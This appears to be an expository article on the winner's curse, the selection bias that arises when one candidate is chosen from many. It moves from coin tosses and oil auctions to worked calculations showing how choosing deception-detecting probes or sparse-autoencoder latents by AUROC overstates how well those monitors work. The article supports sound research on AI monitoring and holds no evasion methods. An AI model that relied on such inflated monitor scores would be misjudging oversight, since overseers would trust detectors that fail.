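# Selection bias when one feature or metric is chosen from many candidates

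## Why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

When someone scores many candidates on the same data and keeps the one with the highest score, that score usually overstates how good the candidate is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a form of selection bias. The candidates might be treatments in a medical trial, trading strategies tested on past prices, or the thousands of internal variables of a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that an engineer could monitor for signs of trouble. The overstatement comes from the selection itself, so it can appear even when everyone is honest and measures carefully.

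Coin tossing is a clear example because nobody has any skill at it. Suppose a thousand people each guess, randomly and independently, the results of ten tosses of a fair coin. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right (½ to the tenth power). The chance that nobody does is 1,023/1,024 raised to the thousandth power, or about 38%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 62%. If nobody gets all ten right, somebody almost certainly gets nine.

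The perfect guesser has a 50% chance of guessing the eleventh toss correctly, like everyone else, including the person at the bottom of the table, who quite possibly got all ten wrong. The perfect guesser's measured accuracy was 100%, the real accuracy is 50%, and the difference is luck. If an observer had picked one of the thousand people before the first toss, that person's score would have been a fair estimate of their ability. It might have been too high or too low, but it would have been five out of ten on average. Picking the person with the best score after the tosses does not give a fair estimate.

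### Why the maximum is biased when no single score is

Call the things among which someone chooses the candidates, and the candidate with the best measured score the winner. A candidate's true value is the score it would get on unlimited data from the same source. Its measured score is then

measured score = true value + error,

where the error comes from the accident of which examples, or which tosses, happened to be in the data. For a candidate that someone names beforehand, the error averages out to zero over repeated samples. That is what it means to call the score unbiased.

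But the winner is chosen only after the candidates are measured. A candidate can win because its true value is high or because its error is high, and most often both are, so most winners' measured values are higher than their true values.

The winner's measured score is, on average, higher than its true value unless the same truly best candidate wins in every sample. In any sample, the winner's measured score is at least as high as the truly best candidate's measured score, or it would not have won. The truly best candidate is the same one in every sample, so its measured score averages out to its true value. The winner's measured score is therefore, on average, at least as high as the highest true value, while the winner's own true value can at most equal it. This argument doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the candidates to be independent of one another, and in practice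 candidates often overlap.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) explains the bias using a single trial with a treatment and a control. If the treatment won, its measured result must be higher than the control's. Conditioning on a win therefore excludes the occasions when the treatment did badly, which raises the center of the distribution of its results. The exception is a treatment so much better than the rest that it wins whatever the errors are, in which case selecting it adds no upward bias. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that sorting has a similar effect throughout a ranking. Among candidates of equal true value, scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low.

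The same bias can arise with only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that test well, analyzes a single proposed change. The change makes the system worse by e, and the test has a random error with standard deviation e. The error averages zero over all possible tests, but the system accepts the change only when the measured effect is above zero, and over those tests the error averages about 1.53e. An accepted change therefore appears to improve the system by about half of e on average, when it actually makes it worse by e.

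### Overstated scores, wrong winners and invalid tests

Inflation is the amount by which the winner's measured score exceeds its true value. For the perfect coin guesser, it is 50 percentage points. Inflation doesn't necessarily mean that anyone chose badly. Gelman (2026) argues in *The optimizer's curse*, a post on his statistics blog, that the problem is the forecast, which is too optimistic because the person making it selected options that looked good. Taking the option with the highest estimate may still be the best choice given the available information, but someone who budgets on that estimate will tend to run short.

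Sometimes the candidate that looks best is also the wrong choice. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post by lukeprog on the forum LessWrong, describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with a number of coins. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels are noisy because the commenter added the difference between two random numbers from 1 to 20 to each true count. Those nine labels came out between 36 and 60, with five of them above 50. Someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins, which is 15 fewer than its label and 5 fewer than the exactly labelled box holds.

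That example depends on labels of unequal reliability. When all the scores are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the candidates in advance, the candidate with the highest score is the best bet, though it will often not be the best candidate if the true values are close together. When reliability differs, choosing by raw score favours the candidates with the noisiest scores, and Gelman's reassurance about the decision no longer applies.

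Ordinary significance tests and confidence intervals also fail when applied to the best of many candidates. A person without any ability, chosen in advance, would get ten out of ten right with a probability of about 0.001. This is the p-value, and it is far below the customary threshold of 0.05. Yet in a crowd of a thousand such people, at least one gets a perfect score more often than not. The standard exact 95% confidence interval runs from 69% to 100% for ten out of ten, and from about 55% to just under 100% for nine out of ten. Neither interval contains the true value of 50%. Since the best of the thousand nearly always gets nine or ten right, an interval that should miss the true value one time in twenty misses it practically every time.

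A thousand candidates with no ability is an extreme case. Andrews and colleagues computed milder cases with two, ten and fifty policies, where all but one were equally effective. The conventional confidence interval contained the winner's true value about as often as it should with two policies, but could contain it much less often with ten or fifty.

### From oil leases to machine learning

According to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, the term "winner's curse" first appeared in a 1971 article on competitive bidding by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. They had noticed that drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico were earning the industry less than it intended. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out their explanation. A tract holds the same oil for whoever buys it, but some companies' experts estimate its worth far too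 high and others far too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to make the highest bid, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued, even if the estimates are right on average. A mathematical model in *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) later supported this hypothesis in a more general form. The engineers also saw that winning against more rivals should worry a bidder more. He may feel fine about beating two or three others, they wrote, but "how should he feel if he won against 50 others?"

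Classroom auctions show the effect. Thaler describes an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students. The students' average estimate of the value was only $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01. The evidence from the oil leases is more mixed. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease on 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used different assumptions about prices and discount rates and found that the firms would have made profits, though 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding lower.

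In an auction, many people estimate the value of one object, and the winner's curse is that the buyer pays too much. Thaler separates this from a milder version in which the buyer may still make money, but less than estimated. The statistical version is close to the milder one, except that one person estimates many objects, each with its own true value, and there need not be any rivals or a price. A bidder who understands the problem can avoid it by bidding low enough, and Thaler notes that the curse cannot occur if all the bidders are rational. For an analyst, understanding the problem is not enough, because the top raw score will still be too high on average and the analyst has to correct it or measure again.

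Harrison and March described the statistical version in management research in 1984, calling it "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler, who named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), say Brown had noted it in finance in 1974. Machine learning researchers found the same effect in programs that pick the best-scoring rule from a great many. In recent work on language models, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* ties its result to Harrison and March, and Xu and colleagues cite Capen's article in their analysis of leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by test score. They observe that keeping the test questions secret does not prevent this inflation in scores, because it arises from the sampling of the questions and would occur even if no developer had ever seen one.

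### The candidates in an AI system

Much of the choosing in AI concerns monitors, which are readings taken from a system to catch bad behaviour such as deception. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those activations, for example to tell honest answers from dishonest ones, and it gives each text a score. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the activations as many features, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. An SAE can have many thousands of latents, so a single pass over the data can yield many thousands of candidates. People also track a system from the outside by its benchmark score, which is its result on a fixed set of test tasks. In that case, the candidates may be the benchmarks themselves, or the models or prompts that compete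 on one of them.

A common way to score a monitor is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example, such as a deceptive answer, scores above a randomly drawn negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. On a set of examples, the AUROC equals the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, with ties counted as half. If three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. With so few examples, one in five latents unrelated to deception would do at least as well (leaving ties aside), so a search through thousands of latents would turn up hundreds of unrelated ones with scores this high.

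The selection set is the data used to score the candidates and pick the winner. Fresh data comes from the same source but has played no part in any choice. A holdout is data set aside for testing, and it stays fresh only while no choice depends on it. If a team tries ten probes on its holdout and reports the best result, the holdout has become a selection set. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that researchers who compare several prompts on one labelled dataset, and then report the best prompt's score on that dataset, can get too favourable a figure. The guide extends the point to feature selection and questionnaire design.

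### Selection bias and distribution shift

A monitor can also perform worse in use because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to choose it and the data it is later used on. This loss is separate from the effect of selection. Suppose a company tests fifty finished probes for deceptive answers on a set of English customer chats and keeps the one with the highest AUROC, 0.90. On a very large fresh batch of English chats from the same source, that probe gets 0.84. The 0.06 difference is inflation caused by selection. When the company later starts serving customers in Spain, the probe gets 0.70 on Spanish chats. The further loss of 0.14 is due to distribution shift.

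If the company had tested only one probe, the probe's score would not have dropped on average between the first English batch and the second, but it could still have dropped just as much on Spanish. A larger selection set would have reduced the role of luck in choosing a probe, and the fresh English batch gives an unbiased estimate of performance on English. Neither helps with Spanish, for which the company needs Spanish examples. Distribution shift can also improve a monitor's results, if the data it meets in use is easier than the test data, whereas picking the highest of many unbiased scores can bias the chosen score only upwards on average.

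## How the inflation grows with the number of candidates

The inflation is easiest to calculate when no candidate has any value, because the winner's entire margin above chance is then luck. For example, one fair die averages 3.5 and shows a six about 17% of the time. The highest of ten fair dice averages 5.8 and is a six about 84% of the time, according to *Learning and overfitting*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Massachusetts. Someone who judged the highest die by what one die usually shows would wrongly conclude that it was loaded.

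The highest roll among ten dice is already close to six on average, and no die can show more than six. Measured scores usually have more room above them, so luck inflates the best score further as candidates are added, though more and more slowly.

### The expected maximum

Most scores are averages over many examples, so their errors roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The width of that curve is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and its true value. If every candidate has the same standard error, we can use it as the unit for measuring inflation. The inflation then depends on the average value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1).

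The largest draw equals x when one of the K draws lands on x and the other K − 1 fall below it. Averaging over all x gives

E(K) = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx,

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the share of it that lies below x. There is no general formula for this integral, but a computer can evaluate it easily.

| Candidates (K) | Expected maximum E(K) | √(2 ln K) | Overshoot |
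|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 75% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |
| 32,768 | 4.13 | 4.56 | 10% |

To get the inflation in the units of the score, multiply by the standard error:

inflation = E(K) × standard error.

Gwern checks this rescaling in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* using five draws from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The expected maximum of five standard normal draws is 1.163, so the largest of these five should average about 10 + 2 × 1.163 = 12.33, which agrees with direct calculation.

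E(K) grows very slowly. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, tabulates the expected gap between the largest and smallest draws, which by symmetry is twice the expected maximum. Half of that gap is 1.54 for ten candidates and 2.51 for a hundred. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, calculated an expected maximum of 4.86 for a million candidates and 6.09 for a billion. The first ten candidates therefore add more to the inflation (1.54 standard errors) than going from a million to a billion does (1.23).

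### The usual approximation is too high

Textbooks often replace the integral with √(2 ln K), where ln is the natural logarithm. This is really an upper limit, and its derivation is short. For any positive number s, e^(s × maximum) is one of the K terms e^(s × draw), so it can't exceed their sum. Each term averages e^(s²/2), so the sum averages K e^(s²/2). Because the exponential curve bends upwards, e^(s × E(K)) can't exceed that average either. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives

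E(K) ≤ (ln K)/s + s/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest, at √(2 ln K), when s = √(2 ln K). The bound is loose because it adds up all K terms when only the largest matters.

Gwern calls the square-root bound "hopelessly inaccurate" in small samples, and for three candidates it is indeed 75% too high. DasGupta and colleagues advise against using it as an estimate unless the number of candidates is enormous. They recommend Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.5615/K), the value that a single standard normal draw exceeds with probability 0.5615/K. For 10,000 candidates, this gives 3.86 and the square-root bound gives 4.29, while the exact value is 3.85. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives another close approximation, (0.2069 ln ln K + 0.942)⁴, which can be computed on a pocket calculator and equals 4.14 for 32,768 candidates.

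The overshoot matters when someone uses the formula to decide which scores are too high to be luck. DasGupta and colleagues simulated 10,000 measurements containing 60 real signals, each about three standard errors strong. With a cutoff of √(2 ln K), they detected about 6 of the 60 on average. Lowering the cutoff to about 3.8 raised that to nearly 14 but also produced more false alarms.

### Useless latents and a hundred texts

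Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 32,768 latents, none of them related to deception. An engineer records one value per latent for each of 100 labelled texts, 50 deceptive and 50 honest, and keeps the latent with the highest AUROC. Every latent's true AUROC is 0.5. We need the standard error of the AUROC to calculate the selected latent's expected score.

The AUROC compares every deceptive text with every honest one, which makes 2,500 pairs. These pairs are not independent, because each text appears in fifty of them. A deceptive text with an unusually high reading, for example, ranks above nearly all fifty honest texts. The standard error is therefore larger than the 0.01 it would be if the pairs were independent coin tosses. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, a paper on medical tests, equates the AUROC with Wilcoxon's statistic, which is much older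 and has a known standard error.

Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, gives an exact expression for the variance (the square of the standard error) with n₁ texts in one class and n₂ in the other:

variance = [v + (n₂ − 1)ζ₁² + (n₁ − 1)ζ₂²] / (n₁n₂).

Here v is the variance of a single comparison. The term ζ₁² measures how much a text's chance of winning its comparisons varies from one text of the first class to another, and ζ₂² does the same for the second class. For a useless latent whose readings follow the same distribution in both classes and never tie, each comparison is a fair coin toss, so v = 1/4. A text's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the variance of such a number is 1/12. Substituting these values gives

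standard error = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂)).

With 50 texts in each class, the standard deviation of a useless latent's AUROC is √(101/30,000), or 0.058. The expected maximum for 32,768 candidates is 4.13 standard deviations above the chance level of 0.5, and 4.13 × 0.058 = 0.24, so the best useless latent scores about 0.74. The exact distribution of the AUROC has slightly thinner tails than a bell curve, which lowers the result by about 0.005.

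The figure is also fairly stable from one search to the next. A second formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the maximum a standard deviation of about 0.29 standard errors for this many candidates, or 0.017 on the AUROC scale. An engineer who repeated the search on new batches of a hundred texts would therefore usually find a highest AUROC between about 0.72 and 0.76, usually from a different latent each time.

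With 1,000 texts, 500 of each class, the standard error falls to 0.018 and the best useless latent scores about 0.58. Ten times as much data divides the inflation by about √10, or 3.2.

| Useless latents searched | Best AUROC with 100 texts | Best AUROC with 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 32,768 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

More data therefore helps much more than a shorter list of candidates. Cutting the list from 32,768 latents to 1,000 lowers the inflation by about a fifth, while doubling the number of texts lowers it by about 29%. The engineer would need roughly 2,300 texts, split equally between the classes, to hold the best of 32,768 useless latents to 0.55.

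An equal split matters because the scarcer class largely sets the standard error. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 texts but only 10 are deceptive. The standard error is then 0.092, which is larger than with 100 evenly split texts. The bell curve would put the best useless latent at 0.88, but the exact figure is about 0.85 because the true distribution has thinner tails, which matter more with so few positives. Examples of real AI misbehaviour tend to be scarce, so this may well be the more realistic case.

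Engineers often allow either sign, because a latent with lower readings on deceptive texts is as useful as one with higher readings. An AUROC of 0.26 becomes 0.74 when the readings are reversed. Allowing both signs doubles the number of scores to 65,536, which raises the maximum from 4.13 to about 4.29 standard errors. Each latent's two scores are not independent, because they sum to 1, but this hardly affects the maximum. The AUROC of the best useless latent rises from 0.74 to 0.75 with 100 texts and stays at about 0.58 with 1,000.

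### Correlated candidates

The calculation so far treats the 32,768 errors as independent, but real latents overlap. Several may respond to similar words, and if those words happen to be common in the fifty deceptive texts, all of their scores rise together. Correlated candidates therefore give fewer separate chances of a lucky score than the same number of independent ones.

The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same expected maximum. If the 32,768 latents consisted of 4,096 different ones, each present in eight identical copies, the effective number would be 4,096. The expected maximum would be 3.63, and the best useless latent would score 0.71 instead of 0.74. Removing seven-eighths of the candidates makes little difference because the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates.

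Partial correlation can have a larger effect. Suppose every pair of latents has errors with correlation ρ. Each error, in units of the standard error, then splits into two independent parts,

error = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × e,

where S is the same for all latents in a given sample and e is particular to one latent. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so S has no influence on which latent wins. It can make the winner's score too high or too low in a given sample, but it averages out to zero over many samples. Only the e part contributes to the inflation, which is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. With ρ = 0.5 the expected maximum falls from 4.13 to 2.92, about the same as for 350 independent candidates, and the best useless latent scores 0.67.

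Candidates often share error when they are all scored on the same texts. For example, the deceptive texts in a sample may happen to be longer than usual, and most latents may read higher on longer texts. If the engineer fixes the sign of each latent in advance, the shared error S averages out to zero. If either sign is allowed, it doesn't, because a positive S raises the scores of latents in their original direction and a negative S raises the scores of reversed latents, so the winner's score is inflated in both cases. When the correlation between the candidates' errors is ρ = 0.5, the expected maximum is about 3.5 with either sign allowed, compared with 2.9 with the sign fixed.

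Correlations differ from pair to pair, and no simple formula turns them into one effective number of candidates. But the upper bound √(2 ln K) still applies. Nobel (2023) points out in *Gaussian Extreme Values* that it doesn't require the variables to be independent, since the derivation only adds up averages. If the errors of 32,768 useless latents each follow a bell curve with standard error 0.058, the expected score of the best one can't exceed 0.5 + 4.56 × 0.058, or about 0.76 (0.77 if either sign is allowed), regardless of how the errors are related.

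### Unequal noise and latents that rarely fire

In the example of the boxes of coins with noisy labels, the highest label tended to be an unreliable one. This effect gets stronger with more candidates, because the winner comes from farther out in the tail, where a small difference in noise matters more. Suppose there are 1,000 useless candidates, 900 with a standard error of 0.03 and 100 with a standard error of 0.06. On average, the highest estimate among the 900 is about 0.10 too high, and the highest among the 100 is about 0.15 too high. The overall winner comes from the noisier 100 about 99% of the time.

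Latents can differ in this way even when the engineer scores all of them on the same texts. Grendár simulated two classes with the same average reading but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3, with 1,000 examples in each class. The true AUROC was exactly 0.5, and the measured AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0155, compared with 0.0129 from the formula for identical distributions. With 50 texts per class, the most extreme difference in spread would raise the standard error from 0.058 to 0.071. On the bell-curve approximation, that increase makes such a latent nearly twenty times as likely to reach a measured AUROC of 0.74.

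A bell curve with standard error 0.058 is also a poor fit for latents that rarely fire, because their scores take only a few possible values and stay close to 0.5. If a latent is active on only three of the hundred texts and zero on the other 97, nearly all of its comparisons are ties, which count as half. Its AUROC is then only 0.53 even if all three texts are deceptive. A latent has to fire on at least 24 of the hundred texts to reach 0.74. If most latents rarely fire, far fewer than 32,768 have a real chance of scoring highest, and the best useless latent scores below 0.74.

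Precision has the opposite problem. It is the share of the texts a latent fires on that are deceptive. A useless latent that fires on three texts chosen at random from this balanced set has a 12% chance of hitting three deceptive ones, which gives it a precision of 100%. Among 10,000 such latents, about 1,200 would have a perfect score. If each fired on ten texts instead, only about six would. Ranking by precision therefore fills the top of the list with latents that have hardly fired. Few of these appear near the top when latents are ranked by AUROC, even if they do detect deception.

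Shuffling the labels at random avoids most of these difficulties. It makes every latent useless for predicting the labels but leaves the ties and the correlations among latents unchanged, so the best score on the shuffled labels shows how high the best of those latents can score by chance.

### One cause of three failures in machine learning

Researchers ran into these problems long before anyone searched through the latents of a language model. *Learning and overfitting* describes a 2000 analysis by Jensen and Cohen that traces three known failures of learning programs to a single cause. A typical program builds a decision tree, which is a sequence of questions about each case, such as whether a patient is over 60. At each step, it generates many possible questions, scores each one on the training data and picks the one with the highest score. Jensen and Cohen call this a multiple comparison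 procedure.

One of the failures is overfitting, which the notes define as adding components that reduce a model's performance or leave it unchanged. Before adding a question, a program usually checks that the question's score is better than chance would produce. *Overfitting Explained* (1997), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, traces overfitting to an error in this check. The program picks the best of many questions but compares its score with the range that a single question would get by luck. If the check lets through 5% of useless questions, and the program tries sixteen independent useless questions, at least one will pass 56% of the time. The same thing can happen at every branch, so the tree keeps growing after it has captured the real patterns in the data.

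The other two failures come from comparing best scores that were picked from different numbers of candidates. Attribute selection errors occur when a program chooses an attribute because it can take many values. An attribute such as age allows many cutoffs, while another might allow only a few. Suppose that one attribute offers 3 questions and another offers 16, all of them useless, equally noisy and independent. Each of the 19 questions is equally likely to score highest, so the attribute with 16 questions wins 84% of the time. The best score averages 0.85 standard errors for the first attribute and 1.77 for the second. Even if every question about the first attribute were better by half a standard error, its best score would average only 1.35, and the useless attribute would usually win.

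Oversearching is the same mistake on a larger scale, where a program picks worse models as it searches through more of them. If a small family has 16 models, each truly one standard error better than chance, and a large family has 1,000 useless ones, the best score averages 2.77 standard errors above chance in the small family and 3.24 in the large one. A program that compares the two scores directly will tend to choose a useless model, so it would do better to search only the small family. With four times as much data, the standard error halves and the real advantage becomes two standard errors. The small family's best score then averages 3.77 standard errors above chance and usually beats the large family's.

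A fairer comparison would first subtract from each winner's score the score that the best of that many candidates would get by luck alone. In the original example, this leaves 1 standard error for the small family and 0 for the large one. According to the notes, most learning programs compare the raw scores without this adjustment.

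## How much of the winner's value is real

When every candidate is useless, the winner's lead disappears on fresh data. Most collections contain better and worse candidates, so part of the lead comes from real differences and part from luck. The split depends on how much the true values vary compared with the errors in measuring them.

### The shrinkage factor

Suppose the candidates' true values vary around an average m with standard deviation s, and each measured score is the true value plus an independent error with standard deviation e. Because the errors are independent of the true values, their variances add, so the measured scores have variance s² + e².

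To predict true values from measured scores, plot one against the other and draw the best straight line through the points. The slope of that line is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the measured scores. The covariance is simply s², because the errors have nothing to do with the true values. This gives

expected true value = m + [s²/(s² + e²)] × (measured score − m).

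The shrinkage factor, s²/(s² + e²), is the share of a candidate's measured advantage over the average candidate that we should expect to be real. It is 0.5 if true values and errors vary equally, and 0.8 if true values vary twice as widely as errors.

When true values and errors both follow bell curves, the line gives the correct average true value at every measured score. If the candidates are also independent, this holds for the winner too, because once we know its score, knowing that the others scored lower gives no more information about its true value. On fresh data the winner gets a new error that averages zero, so its expected lead over the average candidate is its old lead times the shrinkage factor.

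### A worked case: latents that differ slightly

Suppose the true AUROCs of the same 32,768 latents follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.03. With 100 texts, half of them deceptive, the standard error is still about 0.058, because it hardly changes for AUROCs this close to 0.5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.058²), or 0.065. The expected maximum of 32,768 draws is 4.13 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected measured AUROC is about 0.5 + 4.13 × 0.065 = 0.77.

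The shrinkage factor is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0034), or 0.21. About a fifth of the winner's 0.27 lead is real, so its expected true AUROC is 0.56. With 1,000 texts, the standard error falls to 0.018 and the factor rises to 0.73.

| Texts | Shrinkage factor | Winner's measured AUROC | Winner's true AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

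Searching with more data lowers the winner's reported score but improves the choice of winner. If one team searches with 100 texts and reports 0.77, and another searches the same latents with 1,000 texts and reports 0.65, the second team probably has the better latent.

The score of 0.77 is also weak evidence that any latent works, since the best of 32,768 useless latents would score 0.74 on average. The full set of scores is more informative. Its standard deviation is 0.0653, whereas luck alone would produce 0.0580, and that difference is easy to detect with this many independent latents. Because the variance due to luck is known, the engineer can also calculate the shrinkage factor from these two figures: 1 − (0.0580/0.0653)² = 0.21.

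The factor does not depend on the number of candidates. With 1,000 latents from the same population and 100 texts, the winner would have a measured score of 0.71 and a true value of about 0.545. Searching all 32,768 adds 0.06 to the measured score but only about 0.01 to the true value. A longer search is therefore still worthwhile if the extra candidates are as good as the first ones and scoring them takes no extra work. If the extra candidates are mostly useless, the longer search can produce a worse winner, as in the oversearching example.

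### One good latent among useless ones

Now suppose one latent has a true AUROC of 0.9 and the other 32,767 are useless. With 100 texts, the good latent's score has a standard error of about 0.03, so it nearly always lands between 0.8 and 0.97. The best of the useless latents usually scores between 0.72 and 0.76, so the good latent loses less than once in ten thousand searches. Because it wins almost regardless of its sampling error, its winning score averages almost exactly 0.9.

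The shrinkage formula fails badly in this case. Only one of the 32,768 latents is good, so the standard deviation of the true values is only 0.002. The shrinkage factor is then about 0.001, and the formula would shrink the winner's 0.9 to 0.501. The formula fails because the true values take only two levels, and a straight-line prediction is right when they follow a bell curve. Nearly every latent with a score near 0.5 is useless, and a latent with a score near 0.9 is almost certainly the good one.

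So the severity of the problem depends on the shape of the distribution of true values as well as its width. In the bell-curve population, the best latent has a true AUROC of about 0.62 and leads the second best by only about 0.007 on average, so an error of 0.058 easily reverses their order. The latent at 0.9 leads by 0.4, which is much larger than that error.

If the one good latent had a true AUROC of only 0.7, it would win about a quarter of the searches on 100 texts, because the best useless latent usually scores above 0.7. When the good latent did win, its score would usually be higher than its true AUROC. On 1,000 texts, the best useless latent scores about 0.58, so the good one would win almost every time.

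*Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares ways of correcting the winner's result in randomized experiments, reports the same pattern. The bias was largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties between options. When one option was clearly better, the uncorrected result was often the most accurate estimate, because correcting it removed little bias and added noise. In near-ties, some of the more aggressive corrections made the winner look worse than it was.

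### Inflation and regret

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, each estimated with an independent error of standard deviation 1. The "expected disappointment" is the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds that option's true value. It falls as the gap Δ between the options grows, because the truly best option wins more often and its own estimate is unbiased.

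The numbers in the paper were wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants drew attention to them, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction that traced the mistake to their simulation. The true disappointment is larger and falls more slowly than they first reported. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the uncorrected figures.

| Separation Δ | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best | Regret |
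|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

The last column shows the average regret, which is not in the paper but follows from the same assumptions. Regret is the best candidate's true value minus the winner's true value. (Ben-Haim uses "regret" for what Smith and Winkler call disappointment.) Inflation is an error in the forecast, so it can be large even when the decision loses nothing. When all three options are equal, disappointment is at its largest but regret is zero, because no choice could have been better. Regret is highest at moderate separations, where the options differ enough for a mistake to matter but are close enough for mistakes to be common.

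If the scores are unbiased, average inflation is at least as large as average regret. This is because the winner's measured score is on average at least as high as the highest true value, and subtracting the winner's own true value from both gives inflation on one side and regret on the other. The original figures for Δ = 1 and Δ = 2 are inconsistent with this rule, but the corrected ones are consistent with it.

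Among the latents that differ slightly, the truly best one has an expected AUROC of 0.62. When the winner is chosen on 100 texts, its measured AUROC is inflated by 0.21, but its regret, the gap between its true AUROC and the best latent's, is only 0.07. With 1,000 texts, the inflation is 0.04 and the regret is 0.02. In general, when true values and measurement errors both follow bell curves, the winner's real advantage equals the best candidate's advantage times the square root of the shrinkage factor. Here the winner has 46% of the best candidate's advantage with 100 texts and 85% with 1,000.

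A heavily inflated winner can therefore still be the best available choice. The latent with a measured AUROC of 0.77 has an expected true value of 0.56, but every other latent has a lower one, so the engineer would expect to do worse with the runner-up or a random pick. The inflation matters when the engineer compares the winner with something outside the search. If a monitor is worth installing only above an AUROC of 0.7, the winner wrongly appears to qualify until its score is corrected to 0.56. The right decision may then be to install nothing, or to label more texts.

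### Smith and Winkler's adjustment

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine the noisy estimates with a prior, a probability distribution set in advance that describes how the true values are likely to vary. The analyst specifies how accurate the estimates are, uses Bayes' rule to get an updated distribution for each true value, and ranks the candidates by the averages of those distributions. If the prior and the errors follow bell curves and the candidates are independent, each average is the shrinkage formula with that candidate's own error variance in place of e².

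Choosing the highest revised estimate does not bring the problem back, though a reader commenting under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* argues that it should, because the revision only produces a new batch of estimates. Raw scores are right on average over repeated samples with the true values held fixed, whereas each revised estimate is the average of the true values that could have produced the observed scores. The choice depends only on those scores, so it reveals nothing more about the true values, and the chosen candidate's revised estimate remains right on average.

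When all candidates have the same prior and equally noisy scores, the adjustment shrinks every score by the same proportion and doesn't change the ranking. When the noise is unequal, it can change the decision, as in the commenter's example of ten boxes of coins. The exact label was 50, and the nine noisy labels were 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The noise that the commenter added accounts for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes. The shrinkage factor is therefore 5/71.5, or about 0.07. The estimate for the box labelled 60 shrinks to 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4, or about 49.4, so the exactly labelled box, at 50, is now a slightly better choice.

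The guarantee against disappointment holds only if the prior is right. Suppose the engineer with 100 texts believed that the latents' true AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.06 when it was really 0.03. The shrinkage factor would be 0.52 instead of 0.21, and the corrected score would be 0.64 instead of 0.56. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection. This makes sense because the winner's score is far from the average, so an error in the shrinkage factor changes its corrected score more than it would a typical candidate's.

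Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get these probability distributions and offers a rule that does without them. The analyst decides on the lowest acceptable value and picks the candidate that would still reach it under the largest error. For a single candidate, this robustness is

(measured score − lowest acceptable value) / scale of the error.

Someone who needs at least 45 coins should take the box whose label has no error. Someone who needs 55 has to take a chance on a noisy box, and the one labelled 60 has the largest margin. The rule helps choose a box, but it doesn't estimate how many coins that box contains.

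### Tweedie's formula

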